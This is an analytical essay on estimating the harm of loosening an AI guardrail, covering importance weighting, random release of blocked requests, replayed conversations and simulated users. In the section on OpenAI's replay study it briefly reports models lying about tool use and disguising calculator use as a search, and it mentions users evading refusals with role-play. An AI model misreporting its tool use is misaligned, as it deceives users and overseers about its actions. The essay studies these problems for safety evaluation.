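Many commercial systems always make the same decision in the same situation, so researchers have looked for other ways to evaluate changes to them. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) studies online advertising auctions that the highest bidder always wins. It notes that companies often can't add randomness to these auctions for business or performance reasons, and it seeks estimates from the existing logs instead.

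Other work uses the randomness in users' behavior. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) considers a service that always shows a given user the same ranked list. The service doesn't control which item the user clicks, so the weights are based on click probabilities. If users click an item 20% of the time under the old ranking and would click it 48% of the time under the new one, each recorded click on it counts 2.4 times. This method greatly reduced the bias in simulations. On data from a video app, with no randomness in either the old or the new ranking, it beat the alternatives but left a noticeable bias.

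Importance weighting can estimate the effect of a new ranking only if users had some chance of clicking the item under the old one. Someone whose request the guardrail blocked had no answer to act on, so the probability that they acted on one is zero. If the refusals come from the model itself, it may answer the same request on one attempt and refuse it on the next, and the answered attempts could provide some of the missing data. A fixed classifier and threshold can't provide it, because they block the same request every time.

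A third approach uses logs from other settings, such as other countries or hospitals. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) applies it to systems that have no randomness and to actions the system has never taken. For a guardrail, this is a more elaborate version of learning from a looser product, and it has the same limits.

Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, instead ask what a company should do while still collecting the log. In their simulation of a recommender with 10,000 items, 1,000 observations concentrated on promising items gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 spread evenly over all items. A developer who wants to evaluate a threshold of 0.7 should likewise release requests only from the band. Releasing 2% of all blocked traffic would also let through 200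 requests that score 0.7 or more, which are probably the most dangerous and don't help evaluate the new rule. Douglas and colleagues also prove that when the new rule makes no random choices, the most precise way to collect data on it is to run it. With a guardrail, this would mean accepting all 150 extra harms to measure them.

### Changes in who sends requests

Even with full overlap, weighting only adjusts for differences between the two rules' decisions on the same requests. Dudík and colleagues assume that the mix of incoming cases and the chance of each outcome after a given action stay the same. The Bing researchers set a similar condition by asking what would have happened "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". The total of 246 is therefore a forecast for the people who used the system that month and the requests they sent. If a looser rule attracts people who had given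 up on the system, weighting can't account for their requests, because they aren't in the log. A 2% release is unlikely to attract them either, because someone who gets through once in 50 attempts has little reason to come back.

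## How many blocked requests must be let through to learn their harm?

Exploration means letting a random share of normally blocked requests through to see what follows, as in the 2% release above. The number of requests needed depends mainly on how rare the harm is. In the invented example, 600 released requests would probably be enough to discredit the naive forecast of 3 extra harms, but not to tell whether the true figure is closer to 50 or 400. To get a precise estimate, the developer has to observe many harms, all of which result from the release.

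### How Stripe measured the fraud it was blocking

Stripe turned to exploration after retraining its fraud model went badly, as its employee Michael Manapat recounted in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* (2018). The company trained its first model on payments from January to September 2013, tested it on payments from October, and blocked every payment that scored above 50. It left out the last two months of the year to allow about 60 days for disputes to arrive, since cardholders can take weeks to notice and dispute a charge.

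A year later, Stripe repeated the procedure on newer payments, with the same algorithm and inputs. The new model did much worse in testing, and then did badly in production too. Manapat thinks that adaptation by fraudsters, the usual explanation, is real but can't account for such a large drop. The first model had been blocking payments all year, so Stripe could train and test the second only on payments that the first had allowed. In an earlier talk of the same title (2015), Manapat points out that a model trained this way learns mostly to detect the fraud its predecessor missed.

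Stripe first addressed this by allowing a random 5% of the payments it would otherwise have blocked and counting each of them 20 times. Manapat illustrates the calculation with made-up figures for a million payments. Of the 900,000 that score below 50, 10,000 are fraudulent. Of the 100,000 that score above 50, Stripe releases 5,000, and 4,000 of those are fraudulent. Counted 20 times each, those 4,000 represent 80,000 fraudulent payments, which brings the total to about 90,000. The model therefore catches 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89% of all fraud (its recall). Stripe can use the same records to test other thresholds and models.

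The method assumes that payments are independent, but often they aren't. A fraudster whose card is declined may try it ten times in a row, so Manapat recommends allowing or blocking all the attempts in a checkout session together. A guardrail needs the same precaution, both for accuracy and for safety. If every request has its own 2% chance of release, someone who rewords a blocked request 50 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. The developer can avoid this by making the random choice once for each user.

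The online lender Monedo also ran such an experiment, on small loans in Spain. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66% of 1,967 loans approved at random went bad, compared with 39% of those Monedo approved in the usual way. The random sample included people Monedo would have accepted anyway, so the rate among those it would have refused was probably even higher. Because bad loans were so common, fewer than 2,000 approvals were enough to measure the rate to within about two percentage points, but harm from AI requests is usually far rarer.

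### How precise a small release is

The 2% release causes 3 harms on average, but the actual number depends on which requests the guardrail happens to release. Suppose that 150 requests in the band would cause harm if allowed, and that each has the same independent chance *q* of release. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the weighted estimate and the true figure, is then:

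standard error = √(150 × (1 − *q*) / *q*)

| Share of band released | Requests released | Average harms caused | Standard error around 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 3 | 86 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 15 | 37 |
| 50% | 15,000 | 75 | 12 |

With a 2% release, a developer has about a one in five chance of seeing zero harms or one, which would give a forecast of 0 or 50. The developer also has about a one in twelve chance of seeing six or more, which would give a forecast of at least 300. A developer who saw exactly 3 harms could conclude with 95% confidence only that the whole band would cause between about 30 and 440 harms.

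That is still enough to reject the naive forecast of 3. It also casts doubt on the more careful forecast of 30, because if 30 were right, the developer would see 3 or more harms only about 2% of the time. The developer can therefore use a small release to distinguish between forecasts that differ by a large factor.

For small releases, the error as a share of the forecast is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of harms observed. The developer needs to see about 16 harms to reduce the error to 25%, and about 100 to reduce it to 10%. These numbers are the same whether harm is common or rare, but the rarer it is, the more requests the developer has to release to reach them.

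These calculations assume that the harms come from different people. Suppose 15 people would cause ten harms each, and the developer lets through the blocked requests of a random 2% of users. The standard error rises from 86 to about 271. There is also a 74% chance that the sample includes none of the 15, so the developer would observe no harms.

### What it means to see no harm

Drug researchers face a similar problem when a suspected side effect doesn't appear in a trial. They use the rule of three: if an event occurs in none of *n* cases, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this calculation as part of meeting regulatory requirements for drugs. The rule comes from asking how high the rate could be while still leaving a 5% chance of seeing nothing:

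(1 − rate)^*n* = 0.05, so rate ≈ 3/*n*

If none of the 600 released requests leads to harm, the upper limit on the harm rate is 3/600, or 0.5%. At that rate, the 30,000 requests in the band would lead to 150 harms, which is the true figure in the example. A developer could therefore see no harm from the 600 requests and then adopt a rule that more than doubles the monthly total of harms.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no events doesn't prove a treatment harmless, and recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked and how long they followed patients. Both questions apply to guardrails. We have assumed that the developer traces every harmful outcome to the answer that led to it. If it traced only one in ten, 600 releases with no recorded harm would be compatible with a true rate of 5%, which would mean 1,500 harms in the band.

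Harm can also take time to discover. A developer that waited 60 days, as Stripe did, would need to keep the released conversations longer than OpenAI's default of 30 days.

### How the numbers grow for rarer harms

The required number of releases rises in proportion as harm becomes rarer:

| Harm rate in the band | Harmless releases needed to rule out a higher rate | Releases needed to observe about 16 harms |
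|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 600 | 3,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 160,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1,600,000 |

The band has only 30,000 requests a month. For a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, the developer would have to release the entire band for ten months to establish the upper limit, and for more than four years to estimate the rate to within about 25%. If it released only 2% of the band, establishing the upper limit would take over 40 years, and both the model and its users would change in that time.

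Releasing very few blocked requests may give a worse estimate of their harm than releasing none. Douglas and colleagues derive a condition under which trying an action is sure to reduce the average squared error of the weighted estimate. For the guardrail, this means releasing enough requests to expect about one harm, which is about 200 requests if the harm rate is 1 in 200 and about 100,000 if it is 1 in 100,000. With fewer requests, the estimate will usually be zero and occasionally far too high, because a single harm carries a very large weight.

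### What exploration costs and which requests to release

Exploration causes some of the harm it measures. In the example, a 2% release adds 3 harmful outcomes a month to the existing 96, and a 10% release adds 15. This is worthwhile if the developer would otherwise trust the naive forecast, adopt the looser rule and cause 150, but not if the developer would otherwise keep the old rule and has little to gain from changing it.

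Stripe reduces the cost by releasing fewer payments as the score rises. Manapat imagines a risk team that permits $10,000 of deliberate fraud a month. Most of that budget should go to payments that score just above 50, where the model's predictions are least certain. A payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, so Stripe would learn little from its outcome and might release only 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 such payments. But a single released payment can then count as 10,000 payments. When Stripe first tracked its results over a moving 90-day window, the figures jumped as these payments entered or left the window.

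Stripe's approach is less suitable for a guardrail when harm is rare even at high scores. As before, suppose that the 20,000 lower-scoring requests in the band would cause 50 harms and the 10,000 higher-scoring ones would cause 100. The developer could release 600 requests in several ways:

| Release plan | Lower-scoring part | Higher-scoring part | Average harms caused | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
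| Same rate throughout | 2% | 2% | 3 | 86 |
| More near the old threshold | 2.5% | 1% | 2.25 | 109 |
| More of the riskier requests | 1.5% | 3% | 3.75 | 81 |

The last plan follows Neyman allocation. Douglas and colleagues show that if a company knows how likely each recommendation is to succeed, it gets the most precise estimate by selecting recommendations in proportion to the square root of their success rates. Here the higher-scoring requests are four times as likely to cause harm, so the developer releases them at twice the rate.

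For recommendations, this shows users more of what they like while the company collects its data. Douglas and colleagues prove that the most precise way to collect data also earns at least as much reward as the policy under evaluation. With a guardrail, the "reward" is harm, so the more precise plan does more damage.

A developer might instead fix the number of harms it is willing to cause. Releasing both parts of the band at the same rate then gives the smallest error in the band's total. A uniform release of 1.5% would cause the same 2.25 harms as the second plan but reduce the standard error from 109 to 99. Favoring requests near the old threshold can still make sense if the developer expects to raise the threshold only slightly, or if the harms at higher scores are more serious.

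### When to stop exploring

Whether to keep exploring depends on how much the results could improve later decisions. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) analyzes a simple case in which applicants arrive one at a time and all have the same unknown chance of success. Accepting an applicant gives a reward of 1 − *c* after a success and −*c* after a failure, so the decision-maker breaks even when the success rate is *c*. Refusing gives no reward and no information. Later rewards count for less, by a factor of *γ* per applicant.

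After *n* outcomes with an estimated success rate of *p*, the value of the best strategy is:

*V*(*n*, *p*) = the larger of 0 and [*p* − *c* + *γ* × expected value after the next outcome]

*p* − *c* is the average immediate gain or loss from accepting one more applicant. The last term includes the benefit of making later decisions with one more outcome on record. The decision-maker should keep accepting applicants while the bracketed expression is positive and then stop for good, because refusing everyone produces no new evidence that could change the decision.

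Wei proves that the standard for continuing becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate. With *γ* at 0.99, a lender that needs 80% of loans repaid to break even should keep lending if 7 of the first 9 borrowers repay, because the true repayment rate could easily be above 80%. If 700 of the first 900 repay, the share is the same but the lender should stop, because more loans are unlikely to change the conclusion.

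*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) extends this to several kinds of applicants by applying a separate rule to each. A developer could likewise divide the band by score and stop releasing the riskiest requests while continuing to release the others.

To use such a rule, the developer has to decide how many useful answers outweigh one harm. Breaking even at a harm rate of 1 in 200, for example, means weighing one harm the same as 199 harmless answers. The time horizon also matters. When Wei maximizes the average reward over an endless future, without discounting later rewards, the best strategy always accepts some applicants, because the losses from any finite amount of learning disappear in an infinite average. That may be reasonable for a lender's losses, but averaging over a longer period doesn't reduce the harm to a victim of fraud.

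### What can replace a release

A developer can have experts or an AI model review blocked requests, without answering them, to find ones the classifier clearly misjudged. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology safeguards, it rewrote the classifier's rules with feedback from specialists inside and outside the company, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests. In the company's tests, the update reduced the number of biology-related requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%.

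Reviewers see only the request, and the same request can come from a researcher or an attacker. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Legitimate work can also look dangerous. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

Review becomes more informative if the developer also reviews allowed requests, whose outcomes it knows. Suppose reviewers flag 2,000 of the 40,000 requests just below the threshold, and all 40 harms in that group came from flagged requests, so one flagged request in 50 led to harm. If reviewers flag 7,500 requests in the band, the same ratio gives 150 harms, the true figure. This works only if flagged requests above the threshold are no more dangerous than flagged requests below it, which the developer can't check without a release.

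Another substitute is to generate the missing answers offline and grade them. One answer per request isn't enough, because a model may refuse at first and comply on a later attempt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small openly available model, on 313 harmful requests. When the model answered each request once, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 attempts per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. The paper's method can estimate a chance of about 1 in 10,000 of a harmful answer from 500 samples.

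In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues forecast how a model will respond to many more requests than they test. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. They assume that the later requests resemble the tested ones and that attackers don't adapt.

Neither method measures harm, which happens outside the system after someone has received an answer. If 3,000 of the 30,000 answers in the band are dangerous, the 150 harms mean that one dangerous answer in 20 leads to harm. But the developer would count the same 3,000 dangerous answers whether one in two led to harm or one in 1,000.

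Releasing answers only to vetted users, such as professionals whose identity the developer has checked, is much safer than releasing them at random, and it shows what some people do with the answers. But vetting is meant to exclude the people most likely to cause harm. If 600 requests from vetted users lead to no harm, that puts an upper limit of 0.5% on the harm rate among vetted users but no limit on the rate among everyone else. Trials with vetted users are better suited to measuring how useful the answers are.

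Lenders also try to infer the missing outcomes from existing risk scores. Kozodoi and colleagues tested this against Monedo's randomly approved loans. When they ignored refused applicants, their forecasts of the share of bad loans that a new model would approve were typically off by 3.6 percentage points. Filling in likely outcomes for refused applicants reduced the error to 1.3 points. That helps a lender with many bad loans, but an error of 1.3 points across the band would put the count of harms off by 390. The researchers could measure these errors only because Monedo had made the random loans.

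### When exploration is indefensible

Letting blocked requests through at random is indefensible when a single harmful outcome could be catastrophic. A payment company can set a budget for fraud and compensate people who lose money, but nobody can compensate the victims of an epidemic. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5 because of the risk of catastrophe. Randomly letting through 2% of those queries would help about one attacker in 50 in order to learn how often attackers succeed.

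A release would also reveal very little about harms this rare. Suppose 1 in 100,000 requests in the band would lead to a catastrophe. Over a year, a 2% release would let through 7,200 requests, with about a 7% chance of at least one catastrophe. If none occurred, the 95% upper limit on the rate would be 1 in 2,400, or about 12 catastrophes a month under the looser rule. The assumed rate would produce an average of 0.3 a month, so the developer would have taken a serious risk to obtain a limit about 40 times too high.

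Exploration is also hard to defend if the developer can't trace outcomes, because the release would then cause harm without measuring it. Even when the harm is moderate and traceable, it often falls on people who, unlike patients in a drug trial, never agreed to take part, such as someone defrauded with the help of a released answer. Exploration is easiest to defend when the developer can detect the harm quickly and compensate the victims, and would otherwise adopt the looser rule without any evidence from the band.

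## How well do replayed conversations predict real ones?

When letting blocked requests through is too dangerous, a developer can have a model write the missing answers offline. In the most thorough test of this kind of replay, OpenAI's forecasts of how often a new model would give bad answers were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. But each forecast covers a single answer to a message already sent. A looser guardrail also changes what people write next, and a log made under the old guardrail doesn't contain those messages.

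### How a refusal changes a conversation

If a guardrail blocks a question about how to get past a login page, the user may give up, reword the question or try a competing product. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), an interview study about seeking mental health support from chatbots, found that some users came to accept a refusal and others looked for a different system, including one who switched from ChatGPT to Google's Gemini.

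If the guardrail had allowed a blocked request, the user might have tried the model's suggestion, pasted in an error message and asked what to do next. The fifth answer might have done more damage than the first. The log has none of these later turns. If the guardrail sends blocked requests to a weaker model, the conversation may continue, but the user is then responding to the weaker model's answer.

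The log also contains messages nobody would send under the new rule. In the invented example, suppose 6,000 of the 30,000 requests in the newly allowed band are second attempts by people the guardrail had just blocked. Under the new rule, these people would get an answer the first time and wouldn't need to ask again. Suppose also that the other 24,000 requests would lead to an average of two follow-up questions each, or 48,000 new messages. A replay that regenerates one answer per logged request would grade 6,000 answers nobody would receive and miss all 48,000 follow-ups.

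### Measuring the effect of refusals

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, uses only existing logs to estimate how many users a refusal drives away. The method relies on chance in a model's refusals. For example, one request for a story in which a film character hypnotizes her cousin appears word for word in ten conversations with a version of GPT-4 Turbo. The model refused nine times and answered once. If chance decided who got a refusal, comparing what refused and answered users did next is like comparing the two groups in an experiment.

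Most requests have no exact duplicate, so Kireyev uses a doubly robust estimator to compare requests with similar content and similar moderation scores. The outcome is whether the user sends another message after the model's first reply. The data cover 15 models and come from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chats. Some models appear in more than one sample, so there are 19 model-dataset pairs, 13 of which had enough data for a usable estimate.

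In seven of the 13 pairs, a refusal reduced the share of users who wrote again by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The drop was largest for the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and smallest for GPT-4o in a sample of riskier requests. Many users leave after one reply anyway, so Kireyev's figures imply that refusals drove away between about a quarter and a half of the users who would otherwise have continued.

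The other six pairs show no clear effect in either direction. For GPT-4.1 mini, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 0.3, so any effect is small. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it runs from a loss of 5.9 points to a gain of 22.2, which is too wide to tell whether there was a loss or a gain. Many people in that sample kept resending refused requests. Of their messages after a refusal, 41% were empty, which made the model try again, often successfully.

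Users often persisted in the other samples too. Across the 13 pairs, 58% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or rephrased the request. Another 20% tried to get around the refusal with tricks such as role-play, compared with 6.5% of messages after an answer. So even when a conversation continues after a refusal, its later turns are a poor guide to how it would have continued after an answer.

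The estimates assume that, among similar requests, nothing else affects both whether the model refuses and whether the user stays. This assumption could fail if the comparison misses a telltale phrase. An AI model classified which replies were refusals, and a second model agreed with it on 89% of first replies. The analysis treats curt refusals and long, polite ones the same. It covers only English conversations, and LMSYS-Chat-1M doesn't identify users or record dates.

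The users of both services were also disproportionately enthusiasts and testers, and the effect depends on who the users are. The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points in general traffic but only 2.9 in the riskier sample. Kireyev therefore recommends that companies measure the effect on their own logs instead of using these numbers.

A developer can do this only if the model sometimes answers the kind of request in question. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky requests in its sample, and its refusals were so predictable that Kireyev had to leave it out of the main results. A guardrail with a fixed threshold treats every request in the band the same way, which is the same lack of overlap that makes importance weighting fail. The developer could measure the effect of the model's own refusals and assume that people react to the guardrail in the same way. That would give a rough idea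 of how many conversations the guardrail cuts short, but not of what people would have asked for if those conversations had continued.

### OpenAI's test of regenerated answers

Williams and colleagues provide the best evidence for replay because they compared the forecasts from their method, Deployment Simulation, with what happened after release. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four successive models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

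To forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave, researchers had it write one new answer for each of a random sample of conversation prefixes from GPT-5.2. An AI grader checked these answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as hateful content or lying about using a tool. After GPT-5.4 was released, the same grader checked its answers to real users.

The team first registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before any member looked at the real results. The team therefore didn't make its final forecasts entirely before the release, and it tested the method on earlier models only in retrospect.

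According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or 6.7. Here are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers:

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
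| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across all 20 categories, 12 forecasts were too low, seven were too high and one was almost exactly right.

The simulation was good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. They looked at 13 cases in which the rate of one type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven.

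That is a small sample, and nine of the 13 cases come from the retrospective tests. Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts were in one category, extremism, where the prompts hardly ever produced a bad answer from any model and so couldn't show a change. Still, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in all four cases with blind forecasts.

The simulation didn't beat assuming that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model, which takes much less work. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the results didn't support the team's main hypothesis (p = 0.66). Reusing the old rate works well when little changes. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in eight, compared with three of the other nine. A developer can't reuse an old rate for the newly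 allowed band, because the old rule allowed no answers there.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast, whereas reusing the rate from GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of only 3.2. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

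The simulation also can't measure problems rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. In the invented example, a kind of bad answer slightly rarer than that could occur almost five times a month among the 990,000 requests that the new rule allows. This may not matter for rude answers, but it would for instructions that help someone build a weapon.

### Where the errors came from

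A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because of prefix shift, where people's conversations with the new model differ from the logged ones. After the release of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues ran more simulations to find out how much each contributed to the error.

To isolate the effect of the environment, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate answers in its own real conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any difference from the actual rate had to come from the environment. They then isolated prefix shift by comparing these answers with the ones GPT-5.4 had written for GPT-5.2's conversations, since only the prefixes differed.

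The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to run the model and the software that serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed this difference.

Prefix shift was probably modest because the conversations came from the same product only months apart. Even so, misbehavior rates often varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. Changes to OpenAI's instructions to its models may explain some of this variation, but the variation still suggests that a developer should replay recent logs rather than a long history.

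Forecasts can be less accurate when the logs are older, because older conversations can differ more from current ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran the simulation on about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts for recent OpenAI models were off by a factor of roughly three on average. That is still accurate enough to be useful to researchers without access to private logs.

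The errors were about 37 times larger in six categories closely linked to agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. WildChat contains few such tasks because most of its conversations are short and people used chatbots differently when it was collected. A log made under a strict guardrail has a similar gap, because the tasks the guardrail blocked never got past the first request.

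Tools also make it harder to build a realistic environment. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands, and an unreleased model that ran them on live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They then showed a judge model pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked it which was real.

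At first, the judge picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code, records of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. But a request that the guardrail blocked has no original session to consult. The researchers note that the original session helps less when the new model takes a very different path, and completing a task instead of refusing it is a very different path.

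### Why this success does not carry over to a looser guardrail

OpenAI has continued to use replay to evaluate new models. For GPT-5.5, it regenerated the last answer in recent conversations with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Replay works well for such comparisons because both models get the same tasks and many flaws in the simulation affect both.

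When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4, people could ask for much the same things as before and usually got similar answers. But loosening a guardrail replaces refusals with answers for requests in the band, so the rest of the conversation may have little in common with the logged one. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that the method can handle sudden changes in what a model lets people do.

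In early experiments, simulating several turns instead of one brought no meaningful improvement. That makes sense when a new model's answers resemble the old model's, because users would probably reply in similar ways. But it doesn't show that one turn is enough for requests that the old guardrail refused and the looser one would allow, because the user's next logged message is a reaction to the refusal.

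The accuracy figures also describe ordinary traffic as a whole, so the error in the band, the requests that only the new rule allows, can be much larger. Suppose a replay of the invented example finds 10,000 bad answers a month under the new rule, with 9,000 in the traffic that the old rule already allowed and 1,000 in the band. If the 9,000 is correct but the true number in the band is 3,000, the true total is 12,000, and the replay is off by a factor of only 1.2. But the developer wants to know how many bad answers the looser rule would add, and the replay underestimates that number by a factor of three.

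Williams and colleagues also excluded a lot of traffic from the test: temporary chats, conversations with attached files, the business product ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex and requests that developers send through OpenAI's programming interface. They left out everyone who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, too. Someone who plans to misuse a model can easily choose one of these routes, so a replay of the remaining traffic may miss the users who pose the most risk.

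The test compared one set of graded answers with another and didn't measure harm in the world. If the grader mislabels a harmless answer as dangerous, it will probably do so both before and after the release, and the forecast will still look accurate.

A developer who wants to use replay on the band can still use one of OpenAI's checks, which is to have the current model regenerate answers to requests that the old rule allowed and compare them with the logged answers. If the rates of bad answers differ, the simulated environment needs to be improved. Passing this check would make the forecast for the first answer in the band more credible, but it wouldn't show how people would use that answer.

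The replay also needs to include the safeguards that would stay in place. OpenAI runs its difficult-prompt tests without them to measure how safe the model is by itself. Leaving them out of a replay used to decide on a guardrail would overstate how many dangerous answers reach users if another filter would catch some of them.

### Can simulated users supply the missing turns?

To see how a conversation might continue after the first answer, a developer could have a second language model play the user. The developer gives it a short description of a person and the blocked request, then lets it talk to the model behind the guardrail. The developer can run this simulation once with a refusal and once with an answer. However, the second model may play a different person in each run, even with the same description, so the comparison may not be a controlled experiment.

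Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, show that changing what happens to a simulated user also changes what kind of person the language model simulates. Suppose the model plays a user described only as a 30-year-old man, who talks to one of two health coaches. The model may start to play a serious athlete if the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, or someone less active if the coach keeps to generalities. It uses the whole conversation to fill in whatever the description leaves out.

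The average response in a simulation can be written as:

sum over types of user of (share of that type, given the condition) × (average response of that type under the condition)

A real experiment assigns people to conditions at random, so both conditions have the same mix of people. The mix can change with the condition in a simulation, and the result then reflects both the effect of the condition and the change in population.

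A simulation could distort a guardrail forecast if the language model playing the user infers the user's intent from the assistant's answer. Suppose that 10% of the real people who ask how to get past a login page want to break in, and that half of these would ask for more dangerous help after getting an answer. Then 5% of the answered conversations would turn dangerous. But a helpful answer may make the request look legitimate, so the language model may play an intruder only 4% of the time. If half of these simulated intruders also asked for more dangerous help, the simulation would put the figure at 2%. It could also overestimate the risk if the language model took the answer as a cue for a crime story.

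Lin and colleagues detect such changes by asking about traits that the condition can't affect in real people. In one experiment, a chatbot praised or criticized a book to simulated users described only by age and sex. The researchers then asked these users about their race, citizenship and politics. A real reader's race doesn't depend on what a chatbot says about a book, so any systematic difference between the two groups means the simulated population has changed.

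The difference between the two groups is half the sum of the gaps between their shares for each answer. If 50% of one group and 35% of the other say they support a certain party, and everyone else supports its only rival, the difference is 0.15. Most of the language models tested showed substantial differences, although small samples produce some difference by chance.

Describing the simulated users in more detail, and using the same details in both conditions, partly fixes the problem. Details directly relevant to the question usually helped. General details, such as income and education, sometimes made the problem worse at first, and for one model the extra details made little difference in conversations with a chatbot. The researchers also caution that the test can miss changes in traits that nobody asks about.

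For a guardrail, the most important detail is what the user intends to do. A developer can have a simulated user play a would-be intruder and learn how the conversation might develop. But to forecast from this, the developer has to know what share of the people in the band are would-be intruders, which the log doesn't record. A simulated user also can't defraud anyone, so the simulation adds dangerous conversations to count but no harmful outcomes.

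A developer could at least use real conversations to check whether simulated users react plausibly. Kireyev's data include similar requests that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, along with what people wrote next. If simulated users leave or rephrase much more or less often than those people did, the developer has little reason to trust how the simulated users behave in the band.

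Simulated conversations are more useful for finding faults than for estimating how often harm will occur. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents in simulated conversations before customers use them. The tests have caught problems such as failed calls to the bank's software tools. The tools' responses in the simulation are partly synthetic, and Nubank doesn't expect it to reproduce real use exactly. The bank decides what to deploy based on live tests with customers.

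## How do misusers respond to a looser rule?

Replay, weighting and simulated users all start from requests that people sent under the old rule. A looser rule can change who sends requests and what they ask for. This adaptation can add harm that doesn't show up in a log and may not show up in a small random release either. In the invented example, it could raise the monthly total to 546 harmful outcomes, compared with the 246 predicted from exploration.

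### Three responses missing from the log

Some people never send a harmful request because they expect the guardrail to block it. The log has no record of what they would have asked, but a looser rule may lead them to ask it. A rule that deters more people has fewer harmful requests in its log, so loosening it looks safer.

Other people already misuse the system but limit themselves to what the old rule allows. When the rule loosens, they can ask for something closer to what they want, or reword a request that used to score too high.

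Success also encourages further attempts. Someone who gets a useful answer may come back for more and tell others what worked. The old rule blocks every request that the looser rule would newly allow, so while it is in place, nobody succeeds with those requests and has a result to repeat or share.

Harmless users adapt too. A programmer who gave up on the system after several refusals may return if the rule is loosened, so replaying logs can also underestimate the benefits of loosening it.

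### When an attempt is worth making

A simple model shows why a small release may not attract people the old rule deters. Suppose someone tries to misuse the system only if:

value × chance of success > cost

Suppose a success is worth 20 to a misuser, and the drawbacks of an attempt, including time, fees and the risk of losing an account or facing prosecution, total 1 in the same units. An attempt is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 5%. If 2% of requests in the band are released at random, the expected gain is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4, which is less than 1, so the person doesn't try. Under the new rule every request in the band gets through, so the expected gain is 20 and the person tries.

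A developer who releases 2% of the band sees 3 harms on average and correctly forecasts 150 for the people who currently send those requests. Suppose the new rule then attracts enough newcomers to triple the harmful requests in the band, from 150 to 450. Total harm is then 96 + 450 = 546, which is 300 more than the exploration estimate of 246, even though the developer did the weighting correctly. The increase would be hard to see in traffic counts, because 300 extra requests would enlarge the band by only 1%.

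A larger release would attract some of these people, but not necessarily all. Suppose 100 of the 300 extra harmful requests would come from people who value success at 20, and the other 200 from people who value it at 5. If the burden of making a request is 1 on the same scale, the second group needs a chance of success above 20% to make trying worthwhile.

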